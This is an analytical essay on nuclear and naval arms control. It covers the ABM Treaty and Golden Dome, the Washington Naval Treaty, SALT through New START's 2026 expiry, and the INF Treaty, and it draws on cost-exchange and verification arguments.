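Robert McNamara did this calculation for a system called Nike-X in the *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, written around the end of 1966. A light version would have had 2,300 interceptors and an estimated cost of about $10 billion, though McNamara expected the final cost to be 50 to 100 percent higher.

Without an anti-ballistic missile system, a Soviet first strike in 1976 would kill about 100 million Americans. The light version of the system would cut this to 15 million if the Soviet Union did nothing in response, which McNamara called a "most unrealistic assumption". If the Soviet Union added 200 mobile missiles, the figure would rise to 90 million. A version costing twice as much would cut deaths to 10 million at first, but a larger Soviet response would raise them to 75 million.

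The cost comparison was less one-sided than in the example and depended on how many American deaths Soviet leaders thought they had to threaten in order to deter an attack. If 22 million was enough, they could offset four dollars of American defence by spending one dollar. At 44 million the costs would be equal, and at 66 million the Soviet Union would have to spend more than the United States.

Kitchen (1966), a State Department official, noted that some of these estimates had favoured the offence by 100 to 1 five years earlier, and that the Pentagon had still put the ratio at between 2 and 4 to 1 a year earlier. The new figure was about even, partly because it included what the Soviet Union would have to spend to protect its missiles from increasingly accurate American ones. The Soviet Union could save money by leaving new missiles unprotected, but its leaders might then feel pressed to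 fire them early in a crisis.

McNamara's case therefore required only that the Soviet Union could afford to restore its deterrent and would do so at almost any price, even if offence was not much cheaper than defence. He could be fairly confident of this because the United States was doing the same. The Soviet system around Moscow was due to have 96 launchers by about 1970, and American planners feared that a larger one would follow. As Kitchen describes, they planned to raise the number of American missile warheads from about 1,400 in 1966 to more than 4,000 in 1972 without adding launchers. Each Minuteman III would carry three warheads and each Poseidon up to fourteen.

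MIRVs also made the competition more dangerous. An accurate warhead can destroy a missile in its silo, so a state that bought MIRVs to get past its rival's defences also threatened its rival's missiles. Kitchen warned that the growing American stock of warheads might look destabilising.

### Why the two governments agreed

In June 1967 McNamara explained to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, why missile defences were destabilising. Kosygin was bemused, according to the National Security Archive (2021), a research institute at George Washington University. That September McNamara argued in public that the Soviet Union would respond to a heavy American system by building enough missiles to "cancel out our defensive advantage". In the same speech he announced a light system to defend against China, so the Pentagon released the text as *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967).

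Doubts about whether the systems would work strengthened McNamara's case. Nobody knew how well radars could tell warheads from decoys, or how many nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere it would take to blind them. The computers had to be programmed for a battle that nobody could rehearse. He also pointed out that if the United States had built the $13 to $14 billion system the Army proposed in 1959, most of it would have needed replacing almost before it was working. According to the Office of the Historian, the Joint Chiefs of Staff accepted that no defence could stop an all-out attack, but they thought that saving some lives would justify the cost.

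A government put off by the cost of a missile defence, or by doubts about it, could decide not to build one without seeking a treaty. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) gives a political reason for wanting a treaty. President Johnson wanted to avoid an expensive arms race, but feared that conservatives would punish him if he held back alone. An agreement that also bound the Soviet Union would protect him. The Soviet government at first refused to negotiate, and by the time it agreed, Johnson was about to leave office.

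His successor, Nixon, had promised voters that he would restore American superiority. Maurer shows that Nixon's defence secretary, Melvin Laird, and Laird's deputy, David Packard, believed American electronics and computing would eventually produce better missile defences than anything the Soviet Union could build. In March 1969 Laird proposed Safeguard, a system of twelve sites. That August the Senate split 50–50 on funding for the first phase, and the vice president broke the tie in its favour.

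Laird and Packard concluded that Congress would not pay for all twelve sites soon. They then began to support a strict limit that would hold the Soviet Union to the two sites Congress had authorised. In April 1970 the United States proposed one or two sites each, and the Soviet negotiators accepted the principle at once. When Congress later seemed willing to fund more sites, Laird and Packard tried to withdraw the offer. They asked for four American sites to one Soviet site, and later for thousands of small interceptors next to American missile silos while the Soviet Union kept only its Moscow system. Nixon and Kissinger decided that Moscow would accept only equality.

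McNamara saw missile defence as close to a pure cancelling weapon. Laird and Packard thought the United States could win the competition, like the favoured state in the earlier example of an unequal pair. They accepted equality because Congress would not let them use the advantage they believed they had. A weapon's military value to a state thus depends partly on how much of it the legislature will fund. Soviet motives are harder to establish because few documents are available. Moscow's quick acceptance of low limits would make sense if its leaders also expected the United States to win a technological race.

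Neither side gave up much that it already had. In 1972 no country had a defence that could protect it from a large attack, so the treaty mainly barred the two sides from building one later.

### The terms

The treaty banned nationwide missile defences. Each country could defend two areas, one around its capital and the other around a field of missile silos, with up to 100 launchers and 100 interceptors in each. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington research organisation, the two areas had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart so that they could not form the core of a wider system. In 1974 the parties reduced the limit to one area each. The Soviet Union kept its system around Moscow. The United States chose a missile field in North Dakota and closed the site within months of bringing it into full operation.

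The treaty also limited the number and power of radars. Large radars take years to build and are hard to hide, so these limits gave each side early warning if the other planned a quick return to the forbidden capability, known as a breakout. In 1983 American satellites found a large Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and took the radar down.

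No inspectors checked compliance with the treaty. In 1964 the superpowers had discussed a freeze on missiles, bombers and missile defences, but it would have depended on inspections that neither side really wanted. Coe and Vaynman argue that satellites made the 1972 agreements possible, because by then each side could count the other's launchers from space.

Each side could keep 15 launchers at test ranges. The treaty prohibited developing or testing systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land, but allowed research that stopped short of testing. A complete ban would have been easier to verify, since any test would have been a violation. Maurer reports that Laird and Packard accepted a higher risk of Soviet cheating so that American engineers could keep testing. Against the Soviet delegation's wishes, officials who shared their views also insisted on a clause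 that let either party leave if its "supreme interests" were at stake.

### The American withdrawal

In the 1980s the Reagan administration pursued space-based defences under its Strategic Defense Initiative and argued that the treaty allowed it to test some of the new technology. That technology was not ready, and Reagan left office with the treaty still in force.

North Korea fired a long-range rocket over Japan in 1998, and the Clinton administration planned a limited missile defence against small arsenals like North Korea's. It asked Russia to amend the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty to allow this, and Russia refused. According to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*, President George W. Bush gave six months' notice on 13 December 2001, and the United States withdrew on 13 June 2002.

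Missile defence had become more militarily useful, but only against small arsenals. Decoys and extra warheads could still defeat it, and Russia had thousands of warheads. The United States could hope to stop a handful of North Korean missiles with a ground-based system. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that such a system would cost $23–64 billion up to 2015, according to Boese in *Congressional Budget Office Projects Missile Defense Costs*.

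Most of the new benefit therefore comes from the change in the threat. In the earlier two-state example, a cancelling weapon becomes worth having once it is also useful against a third country. Clinton's request for an amendment supports this reading, since the amendment would have kept the limits on defences against Russia.

Russia's weakness meant that the United States would lose little by withdrawing. The treaty had protected the United States from a Soviet missile defence that Congress might not have been willing to match. After the economic collapse of the 1990s, Russia could not afford a nationwide defence whether or not a treaty banned it, so the United States was accepting limits on its own systems and getting little in return.

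Maurer thinks the treaty lasted because it gave something to people with different aims. Supporters of stability got immediate limits, and those who wanted an American advantage got time to develop the technology. He calls the withdrawal in some ways the "natural culmination" of the treaty's founding principles. His account explains why influential Americans were ready to leave, but they had been ready in the 1980s too. They succeeded only when a limited defence looked feasible, a new enemy gave it a purpose and Russia could not respond in kind. An agreement on a weapon whose benefits cancel out when both sides have it can thus last for decades, but it is vulnerable to any change that would let one side gain an advantage from the weapon.

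Russia responded with offensive weapons. The day after the American withdrawal, it announced it was no longer bound by START II, which would have removed multiple warheads from land-based missiles. In 2018 President Vladimir Putin unveiled several new weapons designed to evade missile defences, including a manoeuvring glide vehicle and a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and presented them as an answer to the withdrawal. Russia might have built some of them anyway, since work on the glide vehicle had begun in the 1980s.

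### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a much larger missile defence, now called Golden Dome. He put its cost at $175 billion and said it would be ready within three years. The programme's head, General Michael Guetlein, has since raised the figure to $185 billion. CBO, in *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026), estimated that a system with the capabilities Trump asked for would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The Pentagon has not published Golden Dome's full design, so Guetlein's figure and CBO's may be for different systems.

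Most of CBO's total would pay for interceptors in orbit, which could hit a missile in its first three to five minutes of flight, before it releases its warheads and decoys. One hit would destroy all of them, which would remove the attacker's advantage from MIRVs. But interceptors in low orbit circle the earth, so at any moment most are too far from the launch site to help. According to The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome*, the United States would need 7,800 in orbit to keep about 20 within reach, enough for two shots at each of ten missiles, and would need to replace each one about every five years. This layer would cost $743 billion.

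That comes to about $74 billion for each missile the layer could engage at once. If a rival prepared to launch twenty missiles together instead of ten, the United States would need roughly twice as many satellites, while the rival would need only ten more missiles. On these figures, the offence has a far larger cost advantage than it had in McNamara's estimates.

CBO concluded that its version could engage an attack by North Korea or a small one by Russia or China, but that a full-scale Russian or Chinese attack could overwhelm it. Supporters think defending against the smaller attacks is worth the money. The Heritage Foundation's *Missile Defense for the 21st Century* argues that North Korean and Iranian missiles may one day be as sophisticated as Russian or Chinese ones, and that a rival might fire a few nuclear weapons to coerce the United States. However, regional powers can also add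 missiles and decoys, and CBO expects that a new American defence might prompt them to do so.

Russia and China called the plan deeply destabilising in a joint statement in May 2025. CBO notes that their existing forces could overwhelm its version of the system, but that they might still enlarge their arsenals to make sure. Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, judge that highly effective countermeasures are within easy reach of both countries. Some Russian commentators treat the programme mainly as an American expense. It could ruin the American budget, according to the headline of an *Izvestia* article by Kornev and Leonova (2026).

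Congress again constrains missile defence, this time Golden Dome. *Senators question Golden Dome feasibility* (Novelly, 2026) reports that the programme received $24.4 billion last year through a procedure that lets the Republican majority pass spending without Democratic votes. Almost all of the $17.5 billion requested this year depends on the same procedure. At a hearing in September 2026, Senator Angus King said that nationwide coverage appeared to be "not in the cards" and asked who would be protected.

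The Space Force has awarded twelve companies contracts worth $3.2 billion to work on space-based interceptors, and aims to demonstrate a working capability by 2028. Its chief, General Chance Saltzman, said in 2025 that he was fairly sure American industry could solve the technical problems. Laird and Packard had the same confidence in American technology in 1969, but McNamara, besides doubting the technology, had pointed out that even a defence that works as designed loses much of its value if the other side can afford to add missiles.

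## Limits on battleships and strategic nuclear weapons

When rivals make an agreement about a weapon they prize, they usually cap it rather than abolish it. The main naval powers did this with battleships in 1922. The United States and the Soviet Union did it with strategic nuclear weapons, those able to reach the other's homeland, in 1972, on the same day they signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Knox (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits*, counts eight agreements between Washington and Moscow on strategic forces since then, none of which abolished the weapons. Even caps are uncommon. Of the nine countries with nuclear weapons, only the United States and Russia have ever negotiated limits on their arsenals, as Perkovich points out in *No Losers*.

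### The Washington Naval Treaty

In 1921 governments measured a navy by its capital ships, meaning battleships and the faster, more thinly armoured battlecruisers. The United States, Britain and Japan all had new ones under construction or on order and were struggling to pay for them. Japan's navy was taking nearly a third of the national budget, and Congress was losing interest in finishing the American ships.

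The American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the Washington conference in November 1921 by naming 66 finished or unfinished ships he wanted to scrap: 30 American, 19 British and 17 Japanese. The treaty of February 1922 followed his plan closely. With a few exceptions, the parties would build no capital ships for ten years, and no new one could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. Britain and the United States could eventually have 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each.

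Japan had wanted seven tons for every ten American ones and had to accept six. On a common rule of thumb, a fleet's fighting power grows with the square of the number of ships, so seven ships have about half the power of ten, and six have little more than a third. The United States and Britain helped persuade Japan to accept the lower ratio by promising not to build new fortifications or naval bases on most of their islands in the western Pacific, which made it harder for either to fight near Japan.

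Coe and Vaynman explain that spies and newspapers could count capital ships without shipyard inspections, because the ships were massive, took years to build and were usually built in the open. The British Admiralty thought there could be "no real doubt as to the facts" about numbers of ships or the size of their guns. Small excesses in tonnage were harder to detect, but governments regarded them as marginal. Slow construction also protected the parties against a breakout, since a state that saw a rival start a battleship had years to respond.

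Most admirals still considered the battleship the core of sea power, so the treaty is a clear counterexample to the idea that states restrict only weapons they consider unimportant. But battleships existed largely to fight other battleships. When the navies shrank together, each saved money and kept roughly the same chances against the others, as one would expect with a cancelling weapon.

### Cruisers, carriers and Japan's departure

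The treaty limited cruisers to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit how many a navy could have. The parties soon began building cruisers of the maximum permitted size. A 1927 conference at Geneva failed to stop this because Britain wanted many small cruisers to protect its trade routes, while the United States wanted fewer, larger ones. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 capped cruisers, destroyers and submarines for Britain, the United States and Japan, but France and Italy did not accept those limits.

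Aircraft carriers were new in 1922, and the Washington treaty gave them a generous separate allowance. It also let navies convert some hulls they would otherwise have had to scrap. The United States turned two battlecruisers into the carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, and Japan converted two hulls into *Akagi* and *Kaga*. Both Japanese ships took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941.

Coe and Vaynman credit the naval treaties with suppressing competition in large warships until the mid-1930s, while other kinds of arming continued. Many Japanese officers had never accepted the inferior ratio, and the London treaty angered them further. Japan conquered Manchuria and demanded equality, and at the end of 1934 it gave the two years' notice required to terminate the Washington treaty.

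After 1936, no treaty limited the number of battleships. In 1937 Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons, and hid it behind screens of rope matting. American intelligence underestimated its size for years, so outsiders were better at counting battleships than at judging their size.

### From SALT to New START

In a January 1967 letter quoted by Perkovich, President Johnson warned Kosygin that a race to build missile defences and the missiles to penetrate them would mean "colossal costs without substantially enhancing the security of our own peoples". He was describing weapons whose advantages cancel out when both sides build them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026), the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began after the Soviet Union had reached rough parity in strategic forces, which it had lacked in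 1946.

| Agreement | What it counted | Ceiling | Verification | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I interim agreement, 1972 | Launchers for land-based and submarine missiles | 1,710 American, 2,358 Soviet | Satellites | Five-year term ended in 1977, but both sides kept to it |
| SALT II, 1979 | Missile launchers and heavy bombers | 2,400 each, falling to 2,250 | Satellites, with rules against concealment | Never ratified; the United States stopped observing it in 1986 |
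| START I, 1991 | Missiles and bombers, and the warheads assigned to them | 1,600 missiles and bombers, 6,000 warheads each | Satellites, data exchanges and inspections | Expired in 2009 |
| Moscow Treaty, 2002 | Deployed strategic warheads | 1,700–2,200 each by the end of 2012 | None of its own | Replaced by New START in 2011 |
| New START, 2010 | Deployed missiles and bombers, and deployed warheads | 700 missiles and bombers, 1,550 warheads each | Satellites, data exchanges and up to 18 inspections a year | Expired on 5 February 2026 |

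The treaties' counting rules depended on what the parties could check. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, distinguishes agreements that the two countries monitored with satellites, and presumably spies, from later ones under which they also declared their weapons and inspected each other's bases. Satellite images can show silos and submarines but not how many warheads a missile carries, so SALT I limited launchers. Under New START, inspectors could choose a missile and count the warheads on it. The treaty counted each bomber as carrying one warhead, although some can carry many more, so the real ceiling was higher than the stated limit of 1,550 warheads.

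### Why extra warheads are worth less

A country can deter a nuclear attack if enough of its weapons would survive to devastate the attacker. Once it has that ability, each further warhead adds less. In 1968 McNamara gave Congress estimates of what would happen if various numbers of one-megaton warheads reached the Soviet Union. The third column divides the additional deaths in each row by the additional warheads.

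| Warheads that arrive | Soviet deaths | Deaths per additional warhead | Industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37 million | 370,000 | 59% |
| 200 | 52 million | 150,000 | 72% |
| 400 | 74 million | 110,000 | 76% |
| 800 | 96 million | 55,000 | 77% |
| 1,600 | 116 million | 25,000 | 77% |

A country needs more warheads than it wants to deliver, because an attacker would destroy some of them first. If it wants 400 to arrive and expects a quarter of its force to survive and get through, it needs 1,600. If it moves more of them to submarines, which are hard to find, and the share rises to half, it needs only 800. A cap that cut its force from 2,000 to 1,600 would still leave it enough in either case, while abolition would take away its ability to retaliate.

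Cheating also matters less under a high cap. Hiding 50 extra warheads hardly changes the balance if both sides have 1,600, but it gives the cheater a monopoly if both are supposed to have none. In the earlier calculation, a state could accept an agreement only if the probability of being cheated was below *c*/*h*, where *h* is the harm from being cheated. A high cap keeps *h* small, which is why the superpowers could rely on satellites alone in 1972. With a cap of zero, *h* would be enormous, and even very good inspections might not satisfy either side.

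Extra warheads still have some value. A state can aim them at its rival's missiles or keep them for a second enemy, and leaders may also want them for status or as something to bargain with. President Trump told Fox News in November 2026 that "you only need about ten", but that deep cuts were hard for him, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump says after talks with Xi and Putin* (2026) reports that he said later that day that giving up half of 4,000 weapons was hard "psychologically".

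### Whether the caps changed anything

Launcher limits did not stop the greatest nuclear expansion of the 1970s, the spread of missiles with several warheads. By 1977 the United States had put three warheads on each of 550 Minuteman III missiles and about ten on each of 496 Poseidons. Those 1,046 missiles carried some 6,600 warheads, and the United States had stayed within SALT I throughout. The Soviet Union followed, and by the mid-1980s it had 818 land-based missiles with multiple warheads, just under the 820 missiles SALT II would have allowed. They could carry about 5,800 warheads.

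The American programme was older than SALT I, so the caps did not cause this growth. But the United States was ahead in the technology, and its negotiators made no serious effort to ban it. Henry Kissinger said in 1974 that he wished he had thought through its consequences more carefully.

Some ceilings were also suspiciously close to what the parties already had or wanted. The United States had stopped adding missile launchers in 1967, so SALT I required it to give up nothing, although the agreement halted a rapid Soviet expansion in silos. SALT II would have required the United States to retire 33 launchers and bombers, and the Soviet Union about 250. In November 2001, President George W. Bush announced that he would cut American warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200. Six months later, he signed the Moscow Treaty, which set the same range.

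Critics conclude that caps only record what states wanted anyway. Perkovich recalls the Cold War jibe that countries can get arms control only when their relations are good enough that they don't need it. Caps can also lead to more weapons, because American presidents often promise new ones to the armed services and Congress in return for supporting a treaty. In 1972 Senator Stuart Symington complained that officials were using SALT to "sandbag the Congress" into more military spending.

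This criticism fits the Moscow Treaty well, but not the Washington treaty, which led navies to scrap ships they had already paid for. START I also required large cuts, from more than 10,000 warheads on each side to 6,000. It is hard to know how much credit the treaty deserves, because the Soviet Union collapsed within months of signing it and Russia could not have afforded to keep the whole arsenal.

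New START is the easiest case to test because the United States and Russia published their numbers. When the treaty took effect in 2011, the United States had 1,800 deployed warheads on 882 missiles and bombers, so it had to make cuts. It reduced its land-based missiles to one warhead each and sealed four of the 24 tubes on each missile submarine. Senator Tom Cotton, who wants the warheads put back, says the country removed them to stay below the treaty's limits (quoted in 19FortyFive). Cotton opposes the treaty, so he has no reason to exaggerate its success, but he does have a reason to exaggerate how much the United States gave up.

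Russia began with 1,537 warheads and did not have to cut any. In September 2022 it declared 1,549, one below the limit. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*, American officials later judged that Russia had been close to the limit for much of 2024 and might have gone slightly over it, but they were highly confident that it had made no large-scale breach. Russia had spare warheads and missiles with room for them, so the limit was probably constraining Russia by then.

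Total stockpiles fell from about 31,000 American and 40,000 Soviet warheads to roughly 4,000 each, by Perkovich's count. Supporters of the strategic treaties often cite this decline, but the treaties can explain only part of it. They did not limit warheads in storage or short-range weapons, thousands of which George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev withdrew through parallel pledges in 1991.

A stronger argument for caps that match existing plans is that they make a rival's forces predictable. Planners who lack reliable information tend to assume the worst and build against it. The parties to New START conducted 328 inspections and exchanged about 25,000 notifications before Russia suspended its participation. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator, says the treaty gave the United States important insight into the Russian arsenal (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *With New START Set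 to Expire, Experts Foresee a New Era*). Baker finds no known major failure in the verification systems of START I and New START. Such information can save money even when the cap forces no cuts.

### After New START

Russia stopped exchanging New START data in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, but promised to stay within the treaty's limits. In September 2025, President Putin offered to observe the limits for another year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. On 5 February 2026, the day the treaty expired, President Trump called instead for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty". Six days later, Russian officials said Russia would keep to the limits as long as the United States did.

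Lewis (2026) writes in *The 700 Club* that the United States never formally answered the offer. Schneider (2026), a former Pentagon official, defends Trump's decision in *No Extension of the New START Treaty*, pointing out that Russia had refused inspections since 2022 and offered no verification of its new promise. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention reports of an informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months. After the six months, a source told the Russian newspaper *Kommersant* that there was no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in new proposals. In September the Kremlin's spokesman said talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

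The United States and Russia could both expand their deployed forces fairly quickly by loading warheads from storage, as the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* warns. The United States could add warheads to its Trident submarine missiles, which can carry up to 14 each. Some Minuteman missiles would need new hardware first, according to TWZ's *What the Sunset of Key U.S.-Russia Nuclear Deal Could Mean for America's Stockpile*. In 2025 Congress set aside $62 million to reopen sealed missile tubes on submarines but barred the Navy from committing the money before March 2026.

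In October, however, American submarines still used only 20 tubes each, according to Howard's *Fewer Boomers. Fewer Tubes. More Adversaries* (2026). The fourteen boats have 280 usable tubes in total, and the twelve that will replace them will have 192. The Navy is therefore due to lose almost a third of its submarine launchers, though no treaty requires it.

Lewis judges that the United States, Russia and China are all still below 700 deployed missiles and bombers. His American and Russian launcher figures date from 2022, when the two countries last exchanged data. Nobody outside the two governments can now check how many warheads those launchers carry.

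| Country | Deployed missiles and bombers | Warheads in stockpile |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 659 | 3,748 (2023) |
| Russia | 540 | About 4,600 |
| China | About 492, or 642 if every launcher is loaded | More than 600 |

China is on course to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. *Washington should pursue trilateral arms control* (Kroenig and Marine, 2026) cites a projection of 1,500 by 2035 and argues that treaties between two countries are no longer suitable. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) observes that China has less reason to accept a limit while its arsenal is so much smaller. China also gains more from each additional warhead, because it is still making sure that enough of its force would survive an American first strike. Capping warheads at present levels would leave China in a position like Japan's in 1922, with a formally smaller share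 and a growing ability to challenge it.

A third power also makes it harder to agree on what counts as equal. Perkovich notes that the United States thinks it must be able to deter Russia and China at the same time, and so needs more weapons than either. If the United States insisted on matching the two combined, and each of them insisted on matching the United States, all three could be satisfied only if none had any weapons.

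Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it negotiates. But according to Trump, when asked to stop building weapons, the Chinese asked whether he would give up 2,000 of them.

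Lewis proposes that the United States, Russia and China each pledge to stay at or below 700 deployed missiles and bombers. None of them would have to dismantle anything, and they could check the count by satellite. He concedes that the pledge would not stop China from adding warheads, the same gap the superpowers left in SALT I.

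## The INF Treaty and its collapse

In December 1987 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty to destroy all their countries' land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Arms Control Association's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance* notes that the superpowers had never before eliminated a whole category of nuclear weapon. The treaty also covered missiles with conventional warheads, and many of the weapons destroyed were nearly new. It ended on 2 August 2019, and the United States and Russia have both since fielded missiles that it had banned.

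### The SS-20 and NATO's reply

In 1976 the Soviet Union began replacing its old missiles aimed at Western Europe with the SS-20, which carried three warheads and was hard to find because it travelled on a truck. The SS-20 could reach any West European capital but not the mainland United States. West European leaders feared that an American president might not risk New York to answer a strike on Hamburg.

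Strategy may have had little to do with the Soviet decision. Vitaly Kataev, a party official who dealt with the arms industry, later said that a few party secretaries and the defence minister had made it without expert advice, under pressure from missile designers and factories. Savranskaya and Blanton draw on his account and other interviews in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, because the Soviet General Staff's archives are still closed.

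On 12 December 1979, NATO ministers decided to deploy new American missiles in Western Europe and to offer Moscow talks on both sides' missiles (National Security Archive, 2009). They planned to deploy 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles, starting in 1983. The table lists what the United States and the Soviet Union eventually destroyed, with rough flight times to full range.

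| Missile | Owner | Range | Flight time | Destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SS-20 | Soviet Union | 5,000 km | 20 minutes | 654 |
| SS-4 and SS-5 | Soviet Union | 2,000–4,100 km | 10–20 minutes | 155 |
| SSC-X-4 cruise missile | Soviet Union | 3,000 km | Over 3 hours | 80 |
| SS-12 and SS-23 (Oka) | Soviet Union | 400–900 km | 5–8 minutes | 957 |
| Pershing II | United States | 1,800 km | 10 minutes | 234 |
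| Ground-launched cruise missile | United States | 2,500 km | 3 hours | 443 |
| Pershing IA | United States | 740 km | 7 minutes | 169 |

Soviet leaders worried most about the Pershing II. They believed it could hit Moscow from West Germany and kill them before they could respond, and Gorbachev called it "a gun pressed to our temple". American specialists thought the missile lacked the range and accuracy for such an attack, but they never convinced the Soviets.

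### From the zero option to the treaty

In November 1981 Reagan offered to cancel the deployment if the Soviet Union scrapped its own intermediate-range missiles, a proposal that became known as the zero option. Perkovich writes that Richard Perle, the Pentagon official behind it, wanted the administration to look interested in arms control so that Congress would pay for new weapons. The Soviet Union had hundreds of missiles in place and the United States had none, so Moscow refused. In 1982 the two chief negotiators sketched a cap of 75 launchers each during a walk in the woods near Geneva, but both governments turned it down. The American missiles arrived in late 1983, despite huge protests in Western Europe, and the Soviet delegation left the talks.

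Gorbachev came to power in March 1985. The following January he proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by the end of the century. His General Staff had drafted the plan and, like the officials who devised the zero option, expected the other side to refuse. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of staff, reportedly reasoned that if the Americans accepted, the Soviet advantage in conventional forces would count for more. Gorbachev and Reagan both took the plan seriously, though most of Reagan's officials and allies opposed it.

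At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev agreed on a limit of 100 intermediate-range warheads each, with none in Europe. But Gorbachev would not sign unless Reagan also accepted limits on his plan for space-based missile defences. In February 1987 Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev persuaded him to drop this condition. Yakovlev's argument was mainly about American politics. He said that Reagan had less than two years left in office, and that Gorbachev needed to sign a smaller treaty soon if he wanted Reagan to agree to one on long-range weapons.

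NATO governments now faced an offer close to their own. *The zero option and NATO's dual-track decision* finds that they had declared the missiles necessary in 1979 but lacked the political will to rule out giving them up. Margaret Thatcher had strong doubts. According to Geiger, in *Controversies Over the Double Zero Option*, West Germany was far from enthusiastic about the prospect of the treaty. The remaining nuclear missiles would have ranges below 500 kilometres, and most of them would land on German soil if fired.

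The final treaty required the Soviet Union to destroy 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, for a total of 2,692. The gap in warheads was wider, because each SS-20 could carry three. If every missile had carried its full load, the Soviet Union would have withdrawn 3,154 warheads and the United States 846.

Soviet officers objected most to losing the Oka, a new mobile missile. The Soviet side said it could fly only 400 kilometres, which would have put it outside the treaty. The American Secretary of State, George Shultz, threatened to deploy similar missiles unless the treaty covered it. Gorbachev gave way in April 1987 at a meeting that Akhromeyev joined only after the matter was settled. The defence minister, Marshal Sergei Sokolov, called the concession a "state crime". A month later an amateur West German pilot landed a light aircraft beside Red Square, and Gorbachev used the embarrassment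 to replace Sokolov. A Soviet document from that October gives a modified Oka a range of up to 600 kilometres, so Shultz had good reason to insist on including the missile.

### What the missiles were worth in 1987

The SS-20 was of doubtful use to the Soviet army. The army's plans for a war in Europe called for an advance of 150 kilometres a day, but General Staff studies in 1968 and 1972 found that troops could not manage even 50 on a nuclear battlefield and that most of them would die of radiation poisoning. A nuclear exchange would have ruined the offensive that the SS-20 was supposed to support. The missile had also prompted NATO to deploy American missiles that seemed to threaten the Soviet leadership. Because the Soviet Union gained little from its own missiles compared with the harm it faced from NATO's, even an unequal bargain could leave it safer. The National Security Archive (2019)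 gives this fear of the American missiles as the reason the Soviet military supported the treaty.

American commanders valued their missiles more. General Bernard Rogers, who commanded NATO's forces until June 1987, opposed the deal because he wanted to be able to strike Soviet territory from Western Europe. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, argued for keeping some missiles with conventional warheads, but Reagan overruled him. These objections came before or during the negotiations, so they are good evidence that the Pentagon did not consider the missiles useless.

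The treaty banned a class of launcher, however, and both sides could still hit most of the same targets by other means.

| Military task | Given up on land | Still available |
|---|---|---|
| American strikes on the western Soviet Union | Pershing II, ground-launched cruise missile | Submarine missiles, Tomahawk cruise missiles on ships, F-111 aircraft in Britain |
| Soviet strikes across Western Europe | SS-20, SS-4 | Intercontinental missiles fired at shorter range, submarine missiles, bombers |
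| Soviet strikes behind the front line | SS-12, Oka | Aircraft, Scud missiles with ranges below 500 km |

The American ground-launched cruise missile was a version of the Tomahawk, which the Navy kept. The treaty did not require the two countries to destroy the warheads, and the United States rebuilt those from its Pershing IIs as aircraft bombs. Some substitutes were worse, since a bomber had to get past air defences, and a Scud was less accurate than an Oka and took longer to prepare. The treaty abolished a kind of missile, but both countries could still attack Europe with nuclear weapons, so it is weaker evidence against the military-value claim than its title suggests.

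Soviet politics still mattered a great deal. The missiles and their substitutes were much the same in 1984 as in 1987, yet Gorbachev's predecessors would not make the trade. Gorbachev's willingness to overrule his generals also explains why the Soviet Union gave up the Oka. Military value does not explain that decision well, since the United States had no new missile of that kind to give up in return.

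The weak Soviet economy is harder to credit directly for the treaty. The Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media links Gorbachev's later cuts to an economy that could no longer support the armed forces. But the Soviet Union had already paid for the INF missiles, and the Oka was expensive to destroy. Gorbachev hoped to save money by ending the wider arms race, so the weak economy gave him a reason to make concessions but did not determine which missiles he gave up. Losing those missiles weakened the Soviet military only modestly, which made the concessions easier to carry through.

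### Inspections and a gap in the rules

Stalin's government had treated foreign inspectors as a threat to its sovereignty in 1946, but Gorbachev's government offered more intrusive inspections than Washington was ready to accept on its own territory. The two sides exchanged lists of missiles and bases, checked the lists on site and watched the missiles being crushed, burned or blown up. In the first three years, the United States sent 129 inspection teams to observe eliminations and used another 64 to escort Soviet inspectors, according to a history on the Federation of American Scientists website.

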